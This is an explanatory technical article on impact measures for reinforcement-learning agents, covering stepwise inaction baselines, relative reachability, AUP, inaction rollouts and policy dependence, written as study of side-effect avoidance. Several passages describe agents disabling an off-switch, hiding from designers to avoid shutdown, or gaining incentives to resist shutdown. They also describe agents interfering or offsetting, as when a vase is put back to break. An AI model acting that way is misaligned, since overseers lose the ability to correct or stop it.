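# How Stepwise Inaction Baselines in Impact Measures Depend on the Agent's Own Future Policy

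## What do stepwise baselines and inaction rollouts compare?

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an artificial agent has changed its surroundings. Designers subtract the score from the agent's reward so that the agent does its job without damaging things. The standard example is a robot crossing a room with a vase in the middle. If the designer rewards only speed, the robot's best route goes through the vase. The designer never ruled out breaking the vase, and nobody can list every object that should be left intact. Researchers call the broken vase a side effect. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote two of the main papers on impact measures, defined the term in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as an impact unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective.

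To score a change, the designer needs a baseline to compare the world with. A common choice is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing for a moment. The designer must also specify what the agent would do after that moment. It might stay idle, pursue some other goal, or return to its own plan. If it returns to its own plan, the penalty depends on the same plan that the penalty is shaping. The best-known published measures mostly assume that the agent stays idle or pursues another goal.

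### States, policies and values

Researchers define impact measures within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The underlying model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states (possible situations in the world), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function r(s, a) that gives the agent's reward for taking action a in state s. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the Markov property means that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This lets an impact measure use simulated futures that start from any state, without information about how the world got there.

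A policy, written π, is a rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward k steps away has weight γᵏ. With these, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the two quantities that everything below relies on:

V^π(s) = the expected discounted sum of rewards, starting in s and following π

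Q^π(s, a) = the same sum, starting in s, taking action a first and following π from then on

The first is the value function and the second is the Q-function. In a finite process with discounting, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. V and Q without a superscript mean the values under such an optimal policy.

A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted value of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Multiplying by (1−γ) brings the sum back to 1, which turns the discounted total into a weighted average of the rewards.

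Impact measures also need a no-op action (∅), in which the agent does nothing for one time step. This has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

### The penalised reward and its three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. One is the baseline, the counterfactual state with which to compare the actual one. The other is the deviation measure d, the formula that turns the difference between the two states into a number. At each step the agent receives

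r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ₊₁ is the state the agent has brought about, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, and β sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. Because the penalty is a price and not a prohibition, an agent can still make an omelette: the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, while the second or two saved by walking through a vase does not outweigh the vase. Most proposals in the literature fit this form, according to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

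The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues showed what happens otherwise with a small grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it when it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on its way. Because the sushi was there in the starting state, the agent is penalized once the human has eaten it. The agent therefore does best by knocking the sushi off the belt to stop the human from eating it.

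This is interference, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later defined exactly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default policy, such as doing nothing. The term that discourages side effects therefore contains an incentive to interfere if, when it is the only reward, some policy scores higher from the initial state than the default policy.

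The inaction baseline removes the problem in the sushi restaurant. It is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen. But the baseline causes a new problem with a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. Because the vase breaks in the inaction world, the rescued vase deviates from the baseline at every step while it stays whole. The agent can therefore earn the reward with the least penalty by rescuing the vase and then putting it back on the belt to break.

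An agent is offsetting when it undoes the effects of its own actions to get back towards the baseline. Here, the agent is undoing the useful work it was built to do.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* to stop this. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its last action. It therefore branches off from the previous state rather than from the start. When the agent lifts the vase, the measure compares the result with a vase still travelling on the belt and penalizes the difference once, in the step in which the agent earns the reward. On the next step the rescued vase is already part of the previous state, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under this baseline, since the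 action and the alternative are the same. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on agents that weigh the effects of their actions on others, adopts the stepwise baseline for these reasons.

Each of the three baselines is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good conduct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a baseline in the side-effects literature is not a level of performance for the agent to beat. Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, but a no-op is not safe for an agent that is driving a car.

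### Two ways to measure the deviation

Suppose the designer has fixed a baseline state s′. How far is the actual state s from it? A simple measure asks how hard it would be to get from s back to s′. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. A state the agent is already in has reachability 1, a state it can never reach has 0, and a state five steps away has γᵣ⁵. With γᵣ = 1 only the possibility of getting there counts, however long the trip. The simple measure is then 1 − R(s; s′), and it has an obvious flaw. Any irreversible action drives it to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred.

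Relative reachability (RR) repairs this by looking at every state and not only at the baseline:

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and x runs over all of them. RR is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state compared with the baseline, counting gains as zero.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases and four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the undamaged state, an agent can reach all four. After breaking the first vase, it can reach only its current state and the state with both broken. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty relative to the undamaged state is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/2. Breaking both vases puts three of the four states out of reach, so the penalty rises to 3/4, as it should when the agent breaks a second vase.

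The discount also matters for the rescued vase. With γᵣ below 1, RR counts it as a loss when a state takes longer to reach, even if the agent can still get there. An agent standing next to a whole vase is a few steps further from all the broken-vase states than it would be if the vase had already broken. Under the inaction baseline, RR penalizes the agent for that small distance at each step, and the agent can avoid the penalty by offsetting. With γᵣ = 1, the extra distance doesn't affect the penalty, so RR gives the agent no reason to put the vase back.

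Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP) the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which do not set the agent's task and serve only to measure what the agent could achieve if it tried. Each has its own optimal Q-function Qᵢ. The penalty for action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

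and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), with Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ does the work that β did above. The division by Scale(s) is there because the size of a reward function is arbitrary: doubling every auxiliary reward would otherwise double the penalty. The stepwise baseline is built into the formula, since each term sets the action beside a no-op taken in the same state. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything the designer cares about, and Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random. The bet is that breaking expensive equipment gets in the way of so many goals that even arbitrary ones will register it.

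Written for states instead of actions, the AUP penalty is the average of |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)| over the auxiliary rewards. RR is nearly the special case with one auxiliary reward per state, which gives 1 for reaching that state, and a penalty only on decreases. AUP also counts increases because Turner and colleagues were concerned about shutdown, though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at serving the right goal. If doing nothing would lead the designers to switch the agent off, then hiding from them increases what the agent can achieve relative to the baseline, and a penalty on decreases alone would not count this.

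### Delayed effects and paired rollouts

The stepwise baseline can fail to penalise delayed effects, as a variant of the conveyor belt example shows. Here the vase starts out safe and the agent places it on the belt. Immediately after the action, the vase is whole, as it is in the baseline state where the agent did nothing. From either state, the agent could still reach every state that involves a whole vase, so there is little or nothing to penalise. One step later, the baseline branches off from a state in which the vase is already on the belt, so when the vase falls, it falls in the baseline too. No step compares a whole vase with a broken one, so the agent destroys the vase with almost no penalty.

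The inaction baseline did not have this problem, because it kept a single record running from the start of the episode. The stepwise baseline ignores every action before the last one, so the measure has to account for an action's consequences when the agent takes it. An inaction rollout does this by simulating what happens from a given state if the agent takes only no-ops. The measure runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and compares them step by step. In the rollout from the actual state, the belt carries the vase to the end and it breaks, while in the other the vase stays where it was. The agent takes only no-ops in both rollouts, so in a deterministic world any difference between the two futures comes from the last action.

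AUP needs rollouts for a related reason, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with an off-switch. The designers will shut a robot down unless it disables the switch within two time steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the robot is on. Disabling the switch at the first step should carry a heavy penalty, because the robot then stays on forever instead of being shut down. But Q(s, ∅) is the value of one no-op followed by the best policy for the auxiliary reward, which disables the switch at the second step, so the no-op branch contains no shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the resulting penalty as 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1−γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 they use in their experiments. (By the definition of Q given earlier, the penalty would be 0, because the robot is on at every step either way.) If the no-op branch continues with more no-ops,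 the robot is shut down and the penalty is large.

The two groups read off their rollouts differently. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later moment: their planning agents imagine the action, then no-ops up to the ninth time step, and compare the auxiliary Q-values there. This is easy to compute, but harm that arrives after that moment goes uncounted. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over the whole future instead. For any source of value V, which may be the reachability of some state or the attainable value of some auxiliary reward, they define the rollout value of a state as

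RV(s) = (1−γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(the state after k no-ops from s), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

and then put RV(s′) and RV(s) into the deviation measure where V(s′) and V(s) stood before.

For example, let V be the reachability of a particular state in which the vase is whole, with γᵣ = 1. Then V is 1 while the agent could still save the vase and 0 once it has broken. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

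| No-ops taken (k) | Weight (1−γ)γᵏ | V, vase on the belt | V, vase left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and later | 0.729 in total | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout value | | 0.19 | 1 |

Without rollouts, this state contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the sum in the RR formula. With rollouts, it contributes 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, and the agent incurs a penalty when it puts the vase down. If the agent then stands idle while the belt runs, it incurs no further penalty, because the actual state and the baseline are identical at every step.

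In a deterministic world there is a shortcut that avoids the infinite sum. Write I(s) for the state that follows s after one no-op. Separating the k = 0 term from the rest of the definition gives

RV(s) = (1−γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

In the example, a broken vase has rollout value 0. One step before breaking, the value is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, and two steps before, it is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, as in the table.

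Krakovna and colleagues print the recursion as (1−γ) · (V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))), which contradicts their own definition by applying the factor (1−γ) to the second term as well. This looks like a misplaced bracket. In a world where nothing moves, I(s) is s and the rollout value should equal V(s), yet for V = 1 and γ = 0.9 the printed recursion gives about 0.11. Implementing it as printed would lose most of the benefit of rollouts. The vase on the belt would get 0.109 against a baseline of 0.110, a difference of less than a thousandth, where the definition gives a difference of 0.81.

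Even with the right formula, paired rollouts penalize a delayed effect only when the agent sets it in motion, and they give the agent no credit for preventing the effect afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in the 2020 paper with an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout from the moment of opening predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty. Once outside, the agent could close the door, but the next baseline starts with the door open and already includes the broken vase. Walking away therefore adds no penalty, and the agent has no reason to save the vase.

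In the conveyor belt example, suppose the agent takes the vase off the belt one step after putting it on. The actual state then has a rollout value of 1, while the baseline state, with the vase one step from the edge, has a value of 0.1. A measure that counts only decreases, like RR, adds no penalty for removing the vase, but it doesn't cancel the earlier penalty of 0.81 either. A measure that counts changes in both directions, like AUP, adds a penalty of 0.9. An agent that corrects its mistake then gets a total penalty of 1.71, more than twice the 0.81 it would get for letting the vase fall.

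Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Krakovna told AXRP that she first thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better because it ruled out putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but the door example changed her mind. She now prefers a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, combined with a task reward that the agent keeps receiving only while the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem and doubt that this approach is enough. Many tasks have no single final state to reward, and an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing its task has a new incentive to resist shutdown.

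## Where does the agent's own policy enter the comparison?

In the front-door example, the measure compares the agent's departure with a world in which the agent has already opened the door, so the agent's earlier choice is part of the baseline. The agent's behaviour can also enter through its future actions, because the designer must assume something about what it does after the pause, and through its options, because both RR and AUP score a state by what the agent could achieve from there.

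An example from Alexander Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which presented the first version of AUP, contains all three. An agent plans to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. To calculate the penalty for the walk, it compares two imagined futures. In one it opens the door, crosses the room and waits for one step. In the other it opens the door and waits for two steps. Both futures begin with opening the door because that comes before the walk in the agent's plan, and both end in waiting even though the agent intends to sit down. The agent then calculates how well it could pursue each of a set of other goals from the end of each future.

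### The past

Krakovna and colleagues describe the stepwise baseline as the product of a policy that copies the agent for the first t − 1 steps and takes a no-op at step t. That sounds circular, since a different policy would give a different baseline. But nobody needs the copied part to compute the penalty. By the Markov property, a no-op taken in the previous state leads to the same baseline state (or the same probabilities of baseline states) however the agent got there. The penalty therefore has the form

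c(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

which is a fixed function of the previous state, the action and the next state. The policy π does not appear in it. The policy determines which states the agent visits, and so which penalties it collects, but that is true of any reward. A driver who changes route pays different tolls without changing the price at any booth.

This is why Turner and colleagues can treat the AUP reward as the reward of an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy. They also prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating Q-functions from experience, converges to that policy. The penalty shifts during training because the agent learns its auxiliary Q-functions at the same time as its task. But if the agent keeps exploring, each auxiliary Q-function approaches a limit that depends only on the world and on its auxiliary reward. The penalty then settles, followed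 by the Q-function for the penalised task. The proof doesn't need the agent's final policy to fix the penalty.

The older inaction baseline doesn't depend on the agent's policy. However, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), pointed out in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that one must know how many steps have passed since the start to find the matching state in the inaction world. The stepwise baseline needs only the previous state.

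The agent can still influence a stepwise baseline by moving into states where doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. A no-op at any point would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. This baseline is bad, but it isn't circular, because the penalty for spilling coffee at a given bend is the same for every policy.

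### The future

Let s be the actual state after the compared step, s′ the baseline state and Rᵢ an auxiliary reward. The measure gives each state a score Wᵢ for each auxiliary reward. Up to scaling, the penalty is the sum of |Wᵢ(s) − Wᵢ(s′)| over these rewards. The scores depend on the continuation policy, which is the policy the designer assumes the agent will follow after the compared step.

**No-ops forever.** The agent never acts again, and the score is whatever auxiliary reward comes in while it stands idle:

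Wᵢ(s) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ · Rᵢ(state after k no-ops from s) ]

**No-ops, then the auxiliary-optimal policy.** The agent waits for n steps and then does its best for Rᵢ:

Wᵢ(s) = E[ Vᵢ(state after n no-ops from s) ]

**The agent's own policy.** The agent goes back to what it was doing, and the score is the auxiliary reward that it happens to collect on the way:

Wᵢ(s) = Vᵢ^π(s) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ · Rᵢ(state after k steps of π from s) ]

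Here E is the expected value and the sums start at k = 0. Only the last formula contains π.

A robot stands five steps from a button. The only auxiliary reward is 1, which the robot receives the first time it reaches the button, and γ is 0.9. Stuart Armstrong's post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) uses this kind of button. Its value is γᵈ for a robot that is d steps away and heads straight for it. The robot takes one step toward the button and is now four steps away. If it had taken a no-op, it would still be five steps away.

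| Continuation | Score at 4 steps | Score at 5 steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary-optimal | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 | 0.066 |
| Own policy, which never goes to the button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own policy, which goes straight to the button | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.066 |

If the continuation is no-ops forever, the robot never reaches the button from either square, so the step doesn't affect the score. If the continuation is auxiliary-optimal, the robot is penalized for moving one step closer to the button, whether or not its own goal involves the button. Waiting first makes no difference, because the button stays where it is.

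In the two own-policy rows, the robot makes the same move between the same squares, and only its later plans differ. The penalty now has the form c(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ; π). Changing the robot's later plans therefore changes the penalty for its current step, which it must take into account when making those plans. Whether any policy is optimal under the penalty computed from that policy is a separate question.

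The 0.066 in the last row comes entirely from delay. Nothing else moves in this world, so a robot that pauses and then resumes its plan does the same things one step later, and its score is 0.9 times what it would have been. Damage can look small for the same reason. For example, the auxiliary reward might be 1 for every step in which a vase is whole, and the robot's plan might take it through the vase. If both branches resume the plan, the pause keeps the vase whole for one extra step, and the penalty for breaking it is 1. If the baseline branch continues with no-ops, the vase stays whole permanently, and the penalty is 1/(1−γ) = 10. The auxiliary-optimal continuation also gives 10, because a robot maximizing the auxiliary reward would leave the vase alone.

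### Which measure assumes what

| Measure | What the agent does after the compared step | Does the penalty depend on π? |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, basic formula (Turner and colleagues) | Follows the auxiliary-optimal policy at once | No |
| AUP, planning agents (Turner and colleagues) | No-ops up to time step 9, then the auxiliary-optimal policy | No |
| First version of AUP (*Towards a New Impact Measure*) | No-ops to the end of the plan, then the auxiliary-optimal policy | No |
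| Stepwise RR (Krakovna and colleagues) | k no-ops, then the quickest route to each state, averaged over all k | No |
| Proposal by Lindner and colleagues | Its current policy in the actual branch, no-ops in the baseline branch | Yes |

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* takes over the basic AUP comparison but counts only decreases.

None of these measures uses no-ops forever in the pure form, although several simulate long stretches of inaction. Lindner and colleagues describe AUP's rollout as one where the agent takes its current action and can do nothing afterwards. This is true of the simulated steps, but both AUP and RR score the resulting states by what the agent could do if it started acting again.

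It may seem odd to assume that the agent will drop its task and pursue an auxiliary reward that nobody has asked it to pursue. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which Turner wrote with two co-authors, gives a reason. In its model the agent follows a policy π until some unpredictable moment, when it learns which goal R it should really have. From then on it follows the best policy for R. If the news arrives with probability p at each step, the best π for the time before the news is the one that maximises the discounted sum of

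(1−p) · R̄(s) + p · E[ V_R(s) ]

where R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions and V_R(s) is the most the agent could achieve for goal R from state s. So the auxiliary-optimal continuation doesn't have to be a forecast of what the agent will do if left alone. It can stand for what the agent could still do if its designers corrected its goal. And V_R does not contain π, because the agent stops following π when the news arrives.

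Designers can choose other continuations too. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes an insurance charge for each consequential action of a software agent. The charge is the risk of loss after the action minus the risk after a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. Both branches continue with a fixed policy π⁺, and Chen stresses that the charge is undefined until someone specifies π⁺ and the default. Fixing π⁺ in advance keeps the charge independent of the policy the agent is optimising, even if π⁺ closely resembles what the agent will actually do.

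### Proposals that resume the agent's own policy

Lindner and colleagues propose using the agent's current policy only in the actual branch, since they consider inaction the logical choice for the baseline branch. They do not develop the idea, and mixing the two continuations can penalize the agent for doing nothing. Suppose the robot, on its way to the button, pauses for one step at a distance of five. In the actual branch, it then resumes its walk and presses the button, which gives a score of 0.590. In the baseline branch, it stays idle forever and scores 0. If the penalty is based on the reward that each branch collects, the robot gets a penalty of 0.590 for pausing. A designer who wants no-ops to carry no penalty has to use the same continuation in both branches.

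Armstrong's post applies the same policy to both branches. In each branch, the agent follows its actual policy π for a number of steps, and the measure then calculates how much auxiliary reward the agent could attain from the state it has reached. The penalty therefore still depends on π, even though the auxiliary-optimal policy takes over after the rollout. Armstrong mentions this variant only briefly. In his scenario, the agent builds a second robot to do its work and takes only no-ops afterwards, so resuming its own policy is the same as staying idle.

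To remove the need for a clock, Krakovna suggested computing a single penalty at the start of the episode by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. A reader objected that the expected penalty would then depend on the agent's entire policy. She replied that one could pick a random number of steps, run both policies for that long and compare the two resulting states. This saves computation, but the penalty still depends on the agent's policy because one of the two states comes from running it.

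The most fully worked-out example is an objective rather than an impact penalty. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that a robot increase people's power, meaning roughly how many different goals a person could reach. It calculates a person's chance of reaching each goal from the robot's actual policy, and the robot's policy from those chances, so each depends on the other. The robot's predictions of human behaviour do not depend on its own policy, because it models people as expecting the worst action that its commitments allow. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps the mutual dependence and assumes a finite world in which no state ever recurs, which makes it possible to calculate backwards from the end.

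Heitzig and Potham can naturally assume that the robot follows its real policy, because the goals belong to somebody else. A person can head for the button while the robot carries on with its work. In AUP, the robot itself has to head for the button, so it cannot carry on with its work at the same time.

### The options

For an auxiliary reward, the best that the agent could do from a state is

Vᵢ(s) = max over a in A(s) of { Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · E[ Vᵢ(next state) ] }

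where A(s) is the set of actions available in s. The same maximum appears again inside Vᵢ(next state), and so on for every later state. The score therefore depends on all the actions that the agent will still have, including those it will never take. The same goes for reachability.

Suppose the robot's step towards the button also jams its steering, so it can no longer get there. Its score at four steps is then 0 instead of 0.656, and the penalty is 0.590, nine times the earlier penalty. If the steering had jammed earlier, both scores would be 0 and the robot could approach the button without penalty. This suggests how an agent might lower its penalty by restricting itself.

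The dependence on options is not circular as long as the state includes the condition of the steering. A jammed robot and a working robot on the same square are then in different states, each with its own fixed Vᵢ. It is harder to say what the robot could do if the restriction is a rule in its own program that the state leaves out. The designer then has to decide which policies count as available to the robot. If only the policy it actually follows counts, the maximum is over a single policy, and Vᵢ(s) equals the own-policy score Vᵢ^π(s).

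## How do working implementations avoid or approximate the loop?

RR and AUP score a state by the most that the agent could achieve from it, so their definitions don't refer to the agent's own policy. But at the start of training, the agent doesn't know what it could achieve and usually has to learn this from experience, which its policy determines. An implementation needs a source for the outcome of the no-op and a source for the scores on both sides of the comparison, and the agent's policy can affect either.

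### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues get the no-op outcomes from a perfect simulator. It takes the previous state and returns the state a no-op would have produced, even if the agent has never tried a no-op there. They leave estimating the baseline without a simulator to future work.

The agent learns reachability from the transitions it observes. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry R(x; y) for every pair of states. Each entry starts at 1 if x and y are the same state and at 0 otherwise, as if the agent could never leave any state. When the agent moves from s to s⁺, the algorithm finds every state x with a known route to s and every state y with a known route from s⁺. The new step joins these routes, so the algorithm makes a shortest-path update:

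R(x; y) ← max{ R(x; y), R(x; s) · γᵣ · R(s⁺; y) }

Suppose γᵣ is 0.99 and the agent has walked from A to B in one episode and from B to C in another. The table then gives R(A; C) = 0.99² ≈ 0.98, although the agent has never gone from A to C in one trip. The table records which routes exist, regardless of which ones the agent prefers or what it was trying to do when it took them.

The update assumes a deterministic world. Suppose a jump across a gap succeeds one time in ten and otherwise ends in a fatal fall. After one successful jump, the table would give the far side a reachability of 0.99, when the true value is about 0.1. Later failures would never lower the estimate, because the update keeps the larger of two numbers.

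The recursive formula for rollout values also assumes a deterministic environment, since it uses I(s), the single state that follows a no-op. Krakovna and colleagues tested an environment with an off-switch in which this assumption fails. They report no stepwise baseline results for that environment and refer instead to the non-recursive rollouts of Turner and colleagues.

Gaps in the agent's experience can make the penalty too low or too high. If the simulator returns a baseline state s′ that the agent has never visited, the table contains no routes out of s′, so R(s′; x) is 0 for every x except s′ itself. Without rollouts, RR can then be at most 1/|S|, however much damage the agent has done. If the agent itself reaches a new state, the table contains no routes out of that state, and the penalty is as high as if the agent had trapped itself. Both errors disappear once the agent has explored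 enough. That is realistic in a small grid world, but the table has |S|² entries, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states in larger environments.

### AUP

The basic version of AUP needs no simulator. The no-op is one of the agent's ordinary actions, and the agent learns what a no-op in state s is worth by taking one. Turner and colleagues keep a table of Q-values for each auxiliary reward and one more for the penalized task. Each time the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s⁺, the algorithm updates every table by the same rule:

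Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · { Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max over b of Qᵢ(s⁺, b) − Qᵢ(s, a) }

Here b runs over the actions available in s⁺, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. For the task table, Rᵢ is the task reward minus the penalty, which the algorithm computes from the current auxiliary tables. With the 30 auxiliary rewards that Turner and colleagues use by default, each step updates 31 tables.

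The maximum over b keeps the agent's policy out of the update. After arriving in s⁺, the agent will probably do something useful for its task, but the update for auxiliary reward i uses the value of the best action for i. This is off-policy learning, because the agent learns about one policy while following another. An on-policy rule would replace the maximum with Qᵢ(s⁺, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action the agent actually takes next. For an agent with a fixed policy π, the auxiliary tables would then approach Qᵢ^π, and the loop would appear because the penalty would depend on the agent's own policy.

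Q-learning can also estimate reachability, with one auxiliary reward per state. An agent that stays in a state would collect its reward repeatedly, so Turner and colleagues cap the Q-values at 1 in their version of RR to approximate discounted reachability.

### Why the AUP penalty settles

Turner and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 for finite sets of states and actions and a discount factor below 1. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while its behaviour gradually becomes greedy, meaning it picks the action with the highest current Q-value. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The scale must also converge to a positive limit.

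The proof starts from the auxiliary tables. Under these conditions, Q-learning brings each of them to the solution of

Qᵢ*(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · E[ max over b of Qᵢ*(s⁺, b) ]

Nothing in this equation refers to the penalized task, so agents with different tasks would arrive at the same auxiliary values.

The penalty converges if its Q-value estimates do. Each auxiliary reward contributes the difference between two Q-values, so with n auxiliary rewards the penalty contains 2n estimates. Once every estimate is within ε/(2n) of its limit, the penalty is within ε of its limit.

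The agent's reward also involves dividing the penalty by the scale. Let C be the smallest value that the limiting scale takes in any state, and B the largest value of scale plus penalty. If the penalty and the scale are both within ε of their limits, the error in the reward is at most

λ · B · ε / ( C · (C − ε) )

This goes to zero with ε, but slowly if C is small. A small scale means the agent could achieve little of any auxiliary goal after a no-op. In such states, modest errors in the tables can change the penalized reward a lot.

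It remains to show that a small error in the reward causes only a small error in the Q-function. If the reward is off by at most δ at every step, the Q-function is off by at most δ/(1−γ). Turner and colleagues use a γ of 0.996, which makes this bound 250δ, so a reward that is accurate to 0.0002 can still leave an error of 0.05 in the Q-function. Because δ shrinks towards zero, the error in the Q-function does too.

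The policy can affect the auxiliary values only through the data that the agent gathers, and endless exploration removes that effect in the limit.

The experiments do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Turner and colleagues fix α at 1, and their agent acts at random for 4,000 episodes, then takes a random action 20% of the time for another 2,000. This probably does little harm in a deterministic grid world with a few dozen states, because one observation of a transition is enough to know it, and an α of 1 replaces the old estimate with the new one. But the tables are reliable because these worlds are simple, and the theorem does not guarantee reliable tables after a short training run in a complicated world.

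### What still depends on the policy during training

Suppose that in state s, the no-op and some action a both have a true value of 10 for the only auxiliary reward, so the correct penalty for a is 0. The estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and, for simplicity, the agent already has the right values for all later states.

| No-ops tried in s | Times a tried in s | Estimate for no-op | Estimate for a | Estimated penalty |
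|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |

After 20 no-ops and only two tries of a, the harmless action looks destructive. The penalty, after dividing by the scale and multiplying by the default λ of 0.67, is about 0.53, more than half the reward of 1 that agents in most of these grid worlds receive for reaching their goal. The agent may therefore avoid a, but it can't collect the data to correct the estimate without trying a. If it acts at random 20% of the time and has five actions, it will try a on only 4% of its visits to s.

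With the approach in the first row of the table, the estimated penalty is 0 before the agent has tried either a or the no-op, whatever a really does, so a destructive action is not penalized. Another weakness is that the comparison relies on the no-op, which an agent seldom has a reason to take once it has learned its task.

The training schedules reduce these problems. The AUP agent acts at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes, so its data from those episodes do not depend on the penalized policy. Krakovna and colleagues lower the exploration rate steadily from 1 to 0 over 9,000 episodes and keep it at 0 for the last 1,000. Any error that remains at that point in a part of the environment the agent no longer visits will not be corrected.

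Even so, this dependence is an estimation error. Given enough varied experience, two agents with different policies would compute the same AUP penalty for an action. With own-policy rollouts, their penalties would still differ however much data they had. Q-learning also gives the agent no reason to manipulate the estimates, because it treats the current penalty as part of the reward and its update has no term for how visiting a state will change the penalty later.

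### Learning the auxiliary values first

A designer can keep the penalty fixed by finishing the auxiliary tables before the agent starts its task. Turner and colleagues' planning agents work this way. They have a perfect model of the environment and reuse the auxiliary tables learned by the model-free AUP agent. They use these tables to score the final states of their two no-op rollouts at time step 9, then search for the best nine-step plan.

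The penalty is fixed throughout this search, so the planner's choices can't change it. The model-free agent's policy still influences the tables, which contain any errors left by its exploration, but the planner can't affect what that agent did.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the same separation to a much larger world. They used SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. SafeLife has billions of states, so neural networks have to replace the tables. Training has three stages:

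1. An agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. A network called an autoencoder learns to compress what the agent observes into a single number, and this number becomes the only auxiliary reward.
2. A separate auxiliary policy trains for 1 million steps to maximize that reward, while a network learns the Q-values.
3. The Q-network stays fixed, and a new agent trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|.

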